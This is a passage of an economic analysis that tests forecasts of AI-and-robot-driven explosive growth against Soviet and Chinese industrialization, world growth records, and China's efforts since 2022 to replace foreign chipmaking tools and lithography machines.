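Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, for instance by watching through a phone camera and telling them what to do next. They estimate that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it and people moving out of office jobs would double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. Multiplying the three gains assumes they are independent, but well-run firms are productive partly because they have good workers. It also assumes the extra workers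 have machines and materials. Better direction might have kept the Stalingrad assembly line supplied with parts more often, but it would not have enabled the nearby steelworks to roll the shapes the plant needed.

They also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the growth rate would become infinite after six years, so some physical limit would have to stop it. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, partly because fruit flies can multiply that fast, but this is weak evidence of how soon steelworks could multiply at that rate.

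### Skills and tasks that resist automation

Both calculations assume that machines can do every job in production. In the fifth part of the series, Binder asks whether this is realistic if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all the work people can do remotely. He breaks down the jobs in the fast-growing economy into tasks. More than half of the work either disappears or, like ordering parts and keeping records, can be done without a body. Another 6 per cent is driving vehicles or operating cranes, and 8 per cent is reading instruments and inspecting things. The remaining third requires movement and dexterity.

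About half of this manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit a robot. Repairs are harder, because breakdowns are all different and often happen in cramped places. Binder guesses that today's robots could not do a few per cent of tasks even with AGI in control, including fastening parts by touch inside a cabinet and threading bundles of loose cable. The guess rests largely on demonstrations in which people control robots remotely, which show that a robot's body can make the movements but not how often it breaks down in a year of heavy use.

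Binder answers that people could do what the robots cannot. If humans still had to perform one task in twenty, the existing workforce could support production twenty times larger. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, the economy would reach that size in about five years, and he expects engineers to have automated most of the remaining tasks by then. This works only if the people freed from other jobs can do the remaining ones. Those would include some of the hardest repairs, and an accountant cannot immediately replace an experienced maintenance electrician, though AI instructions might help.

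Someone must also know how to run the equipment. Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machinery without training gained no lasting advantage. Binder thinks AI would have less trouble with this practical knowledge, because remote work also depends on unwritten knowledge and because owners can copy what one system learns to all the others. If that is right, an automated economy would avoid the slow training that held back new Soviet plants. But copying does not help with knowledge that no system has yet acquired, so the first automated chip plant or rolling mill might still go through a period of spoiled metal and broken machines, even if later ones did not.

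### Whether anyone would build it

Growth at these rates also requires reinvesting most of the economy's output. One reader of the series asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder replies in the article that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months, with consumption doubling just as often. He expects rivalry to push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

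He gives a similar answer on regulation. A government could ban the robots, but the factories would go to a country that allowed them, and that country would soon be much richer and better armed. Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder calls restraint unstable for this reason. The argument is more convincing for a ban by one country than for an agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips, because a newcomer without chips could not start quickly.

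Growth economists raise a different doubt. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that standard models predict accelerating growth once AI automates labour, but warns that other bottlenecks may be shaping growth today. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* also expects AI to speed up progress, but forecasts growth orders of magnitude lower. Much of this debate concerns how quickly new ideas lead to further ideas. Binder's calculation needs no new ideas once AGI and capable robots have been invented, so a shortage of ideas would not slow the growth it describes, but a shortage of some material or machine would.

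The person who posted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. This seems fair, because a von Neumann rate is a maximum, and actual growth depends on how people use the output. Rivalry may not favour growth, because countries that fear each other also build weapons, as the Soviet Union did in the late 1930s. In Binder's equation, a country that put half its output into weapons would expand its industry no faster than one that spent half on houses and holidays.

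## What changes when the whole world is the closed economy

The Soviet and Chinese drives divide into five periods, in which the two countries got very different amounts of help from abroad.

| | Soviet Union, 1928–32 | Soviet Union, 1933–40 | China, 1953–57 | China, 1958–62 | China, 1964–78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign equipment | 12–14 per cent of investment at the peak | Machine imports down about three quarters from 1931 to 1933 | 28–45 per cent of the cost of Soviet-supplied projects | Large imports until 1959, far less after the 1960 break | A few plants, then 26 large projects from 1973 |
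| Foreign designs and training | American and German firms under contract | Copies of earlier models, few foreign engineers | Soviet blueprints and thousands of instructors | Soviet experts until July 1960 | Older Soviet designs, then Western and Japanese plants |
| Source of labour | Peasants | Peasants until about 1937, then longer hours | Villagers and workers from older plants | 38 million fewer farm workers in 1958 | Workers from coastal cities, some villagers |
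| Industrial growth a year | 9–11 per cent | 12–15 per cent to 1937, then 4–6 | 18 per cent (official) | Steel output rose until 1960, then fell 62 per cent by 1962 | About 11 per cent (official, for 1953–78) |
| Main bottleneck | Foreign currency, metal, skilled workers | Ore, coke, experienced managers | Engineers, late deliveries | Food | Remote sites, advanced equipment |
| Human cost | Famine with 5–10.8 million deaths in 1932–33 | Hundreds of thousands of executions in 1937–38, 1.9 million people in camps by 1941 | No mass famine | Famine with 16.5–45 million deaths | Cultural Revolution killings, 2,100 deaths on one railway |

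Factories used foreign designs in all five periods. Even between 1933 and 1940, when the Soviet Union came closest to autarky, its workers were making tractors, trucks and lathes to American designs. These cases therefore include several years of fast growth with few new imported machines, but no growth without imported knowledge.

The sharp slowdowns came mainly from purges, failed harvests, and shortages of metal and food. A lack of machines was not the main cause of any of them.

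The periods differ most in how many people died. In 1931 the Soviet state took more grain from a smaller harvest, and the Chinese state did the same in 1959. Chinese industry grew quickly in 1953–57 without a mass famine, so fast industrial growth was possible without one. But China had Soviet credit and instructors in those years, and neither country tried to grow as fast without either foreign help or heavy grain procurement.

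### World growth without an outside supplier

The world as a whole cannot import anything, so its growth is the only complete record of a closed economy. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that world output grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, at 4.9 per cent a year, a rate that doubles output in about 14 years. It now grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes about 23 years to double. Some of the postwar growth came from poorer countries catching up with richer ones. Japan grew by more than 9 per cent a year while adopting American techniques, whereas the United States, with no richer country to copy, grew by about 4 per cent.

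An AI-driven buildout could exceed this record, because human labour limited growth and nobody could manufacture more workers. Binder points out that people consume about four fifths of what they produce today, and that most investment only replaces worn-out capital, since extra factories would have no one to run them. Suppose the world's capital is worth three years of output, 5 per cent of it wears out each year, and a quarter of output goes into new capital. Growth is then 25/3 − 5, or 3.3 per cent a year, close to the actual rate. Investing half of output would raise growth to 11.7 per cent if there were enough workers for all the new machines, and robots could be those workers.

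The record is more useful for showing how quickly particular industries have expanded. World electricity generation grew by about 8 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, doubling roughly every nine years. In Binder's transition, American generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. In the early 2000s, China doubled its generation in about six years, but it could buy fuel and equipment abroad. A worldwide doubling in four years would be unprecedented, although past power industries did not have robots to build their plants.

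### Machines, designs and experienced people

The Soviet Union and China got machines, proven designs and experienced people from other countries. A worldwide buildout would have to find all of these within the world economy.

AI cannot provide the first machines, but the world already has a large machine industry. For the first few years, the ordinary economy could equip its automated part, much as foreign firms equipped Soviet factories. The existing stock of machines would still limit the buildout. Binder writes that the machine tools needed to build robots are in short supply, and expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. AI could get more out of the existing tools by running them longer and preventing breakdowns.

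Proven designs exist for every machine the world now uses, so a buildout that only makes more of today's products doesn't need a more advanced economy to copy from. Engineers know the faults of these designs because the machines have already been built and run. The Luoyang plant had the same advantage when it copied a tractor that Soviet factories had been making for years. The firms that own the designs would still have to expand or license them. AI could then adapt the drawings for new sites, which was the main work of Kahn's Moscow office.

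New products are harder to develop because engineers have no existing machine to show them which approach works, so they have to build prototypes and find out what fails. AI could try more designs and simulate them faster, but someone still has to run a new furnace lining for months to learn whether it lasts that long. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, needed nearly two decades to perfect these machines before they entered commercial use in 2019, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's ‘Manhattan Project’*. If building and testing took a third of that time, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still have needed about six years.

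An economy that doubles every year or two would double several times in six years using the designs it already had. Having no more advanced economy to draw on would therefore slow improvement more than expansion. It would also slow expansion if an important material ran out and replacing it required an untested design.

AI would probably help most with the shortage of experienced people, because owners could copy a trained system instead of training thousands of workers. But the first system has to learn from somebody, and only a few specialists at a few firms have some of the necessary knowledge. Those specialists would have less reason to share it if they expected to lose their jobs as a result.

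### Food, parts and materials

Robots need electricity and spare parts instead of grain, so no government would have to take food from farmers to feed a new industrial workforce. A fast buildout could still make people poorer for a time. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors divert machinery and materials from other uses, and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Higher prices would hurt people with low incomes most, wherever they lived, whereas Soviet and Chinese procurement hurt villagers most.

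Binder also warns that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end this dependence. The two famines suggest that such dependence protects people only weakly, since both governments relied on farmers for food and still let millions of them starve. It did have some effect in China, where the government sent workers back to the villages when industry could no longer count on the harvest. A government with automated factories would have less need to send workers back.

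Specialized parts are a bigger problem than they were in the 1930s. When the Stalingrad plant received steel in the wrong sizes, its mechanics cut the metal down on their lathes. Nobody can improvise the mirrors in one of ASML's most advanced machines, whose surfaces must be accurate to less than a nanometre. Each machine weighs about 180 tons and costs about $250 million, and no other company sells them, so a fire or a strike at one supplier could delay chip factories in every country.

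The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, and doubling that would mean adding roughly a hundred times what the Soviet Union made in 1940. Size alone does not make a given growth rate harder to reach, because a larger economy also has more steelworks and mines to expand from. But the world as a whole cannot import metals it lacks, as the Soviet Union could with copper, tin and nickel.

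Binder thinks minerals would not stop the expansion, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output and even large cost increases would have little effect. He expects only oil to run short, after the economy has grown severalfold, and electric power could replace much of it. His argument is stronger on cost than on timing, since a new mine often takes more than ten years to open. Part of that time goes to permits and financing, which AI would not necessarily speed up.

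The world would be a single closed economy only if every country with an important supplier took part. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. That country would have outside suppliers, but they could refuse to sell. China has been in this position with advanced chipmaking equipment since 2022.

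### China's chipmaking equipment since 2022

The United States tightened its controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. Making a chip requires separate tools to deposit thin films on a wafer (a disc of silicon), print patterns on it (lithography), etch away material, polish the surface and clean it. A factory repeats these steps many times and can't finish a chip without every kind of tool.

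The table gives Chinese toolmakers' percentage share of sales. The figures for purchases within China come from the research firm MIR, as reported in Xinzhixun's *Domestic share doubles in four years* (2026, in Chinese). *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) gives the world shares and combines etching and cleaning.

| Type of tool | Purchases in China, 2021 | Purchases in China, 2025 | World sales, 2025 |
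|---|---|---|---|
| All tools for making the wafer | 10 | 21 | – |
| Etching | 10 | 37 | 10.2 (with cleaning) |
| Cleaning | 23 | 30 | 10.2 (with etching) |
| Polishing | – | – | 12.6 |
| Deposition | – | – | 9.8 |
| Lithography | – | – | 0.2 |
| Packaging and testing | 19 | 36 | – |

China buys about 37 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment. If Chinese toolmakers sell almost everything at home and China buys a similar share of each type of tool, they supply about a quarter of the country's deposition tools but only about half a per cent of its lithography machines. In early 2026, a Chinese industry association put the domestic share below 25 per cent for inspection tools and for ion implanters, which alter the silicon's electrical properties.

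A higher estimate, from Wang (2026) in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, is that Chinese tools made up roughly 35 per cent of those installed in the country's chip factories in 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. Lee (2026), in *One in three machines in Chinese chip factories is made in China* (in Korean), reports from the same data that Chinese tools accounted for only 23 per cent of spending. If both shares describe the same year's purchases, the average foreign machine cost about 1.8 times as much as the average Chinese one. Lee attributes the pattern to factories replacing the easier tools first.

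The 35 per cent probably covers only machines installed during 2025, though Lee takes it to cover all the equipment already in the factories. On Lee's reading, even if half of the machines added that year had been Chinese, the total number would have had to grow by two thirds to raise the share from 25 to 35 per cent, which is hard to believe.

China spent about $49 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025. Domestic suppliers had a 23 per cent share, so about $38 billion went to foreign ones. Three large Japanese makers of wafer-processing tools sold 20 per cent less to China in the year to March 2026 than in the year before. But Xinzhixun's figures for the American firm Lam Research imply that its quarterly sales to China rose by about 60 per cent over a similar period, even though it could not sell its most advanced tools there. Chinese factories are therefore buying many more domestic tools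 while remaining large customers for foreign ones.

Individual factories are aiming higher. Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that Yangtze Memory Technologies wants 70 per cent of its tools to be Chinese, but that its advanced memory chips still depend on foreign equipment.

Replacing foreign chipmaking tools has been less profitable than the sales figures suggest. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao 2026) reports that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers raised revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 per cent year on year in the first half of 2026. Most did not improve their gross margins, the share of revenue left after production costs. The two largest increases in profit came mostly from sources other than equipment sales. Low margins may mean the tools are expensive to make or the firms are cutting prices to win customers.

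### Progress on lithography

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines sharpen the image by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and print the most advanced chips. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, but it still sells China less advanced DUV machines. China accounted for about 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

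By July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at 130 a year. The Chinese machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that chip factories need machines that stay fast, precise and reliable over thousands of production runs, which a few early models cannot demonstrate.

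In June the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the July announcement as an embarrassment for the group. Five machines do not amount to commercial-scale production, so the forecast may still prove correct. The forecast would look too cautious if the company delivered 20 working machines in 2027, about 15 per cent of ASML's yearly output.

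Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which has contributed staff to the project, claims that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its chip-printing machines are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But the country's flagship immersion machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, according to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Zeiss says it sells lithography lenses only to ASML. The two reports may describe different machines, but a 90 per cent share would not make China independent if the other 10 per cent included the lens.

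Chinese factories can print finer circuits without EUV by exposing the same layer several times on a DUV machine. If a layer needs four exposures instead of one, each machine can handle only about a quarter as many layers, so the factory needs more machines for the same output. Each extra exposure can also be misaligned, which can ruin chips. Sohail (2026), in *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise*, reports that the head of Zeiss doubts this method can compete in the long run, although Zeiss benefits from sales of EUV machines. In Feldman's model, the method raises the capital-output ratio but allows production to continue.

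China also has a prototype EUV machine, which a team in Shenzhen completed in early 2025. According to Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025), the team included former ASML engineers, who reverse-engineered the company's machines. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) adds that they used parts from older ASML models. By August 2026 the prototype had produced no chips. Asia Times reported that the government was aiming for 2028, but that people familiar with the project had told Reuters 2030 was more realistic.

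Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that outside experts question whether China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suggests that China publicizes prototypes partly to persuade other governments that export controls are pointless.

The start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source in October 2026. It produced 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use at least 250. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production and that problems with output power and long-term stability remain.

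### Copying without the owner's help

Between 2021 and 2025, the Chinese share of spending on wafer-making tools rose by 11 percentage points. At that pace, it would reach half in about ten more years. It could rise faster as Chinese suppliers gain experience, or more slowly because the remaining tools are the hardest to make.

Chinese engineers knew from the start that EUV machines worked, and some had helped to build them. This probably saved years of research. If the prototype leads to chip production by 2030, China will have gone from prototype to production in about five years, compared with the nearly two decades ASML needed to perfect its machines. But the reported use of Zeiss lenses in the DUV machine suggests that knowing how a lens should perform is not enough to make one.

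New suppliers also need customers willing to take risks. A chip factory that installs an unproven tool may ruin wafers that an imported tool would have processed safely, but the toolmaker can't find all the faults until a factory uses it. The Chinese technology company Huawei now finances lithography suppliers and helps place their machines in factories. Stanciuc quotes an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein who compares this role to project management, because thousands of suppliers and customers have to coordinate their work. AI could do much of that coordination and analyse faults faster, but factories would still have to process wafers to reveal them.

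This test is easier than complete isolation, because China could still buy most foreign tools, hire people who had worked for ASML and take parts from old machines. A country that lost all three at once would probably take longer, unless AI engineers made up for the loss. China relied on thousands of human engineers, so its progress does not show how much time AI would save.

A worldwide buildout would have an advantage over China if ASML and Zeiss took part, because they would need to make more of what they already make, while China has to reproduce it without their help. China's toolmakers have done much better at expanding than at replacing the hardest machines. At its 2026 growth rate, the fastest-growing of the listed firms would double its revenue in about 21 months, even with human workers, while the lithography project was planning only five immersion machines for the year.
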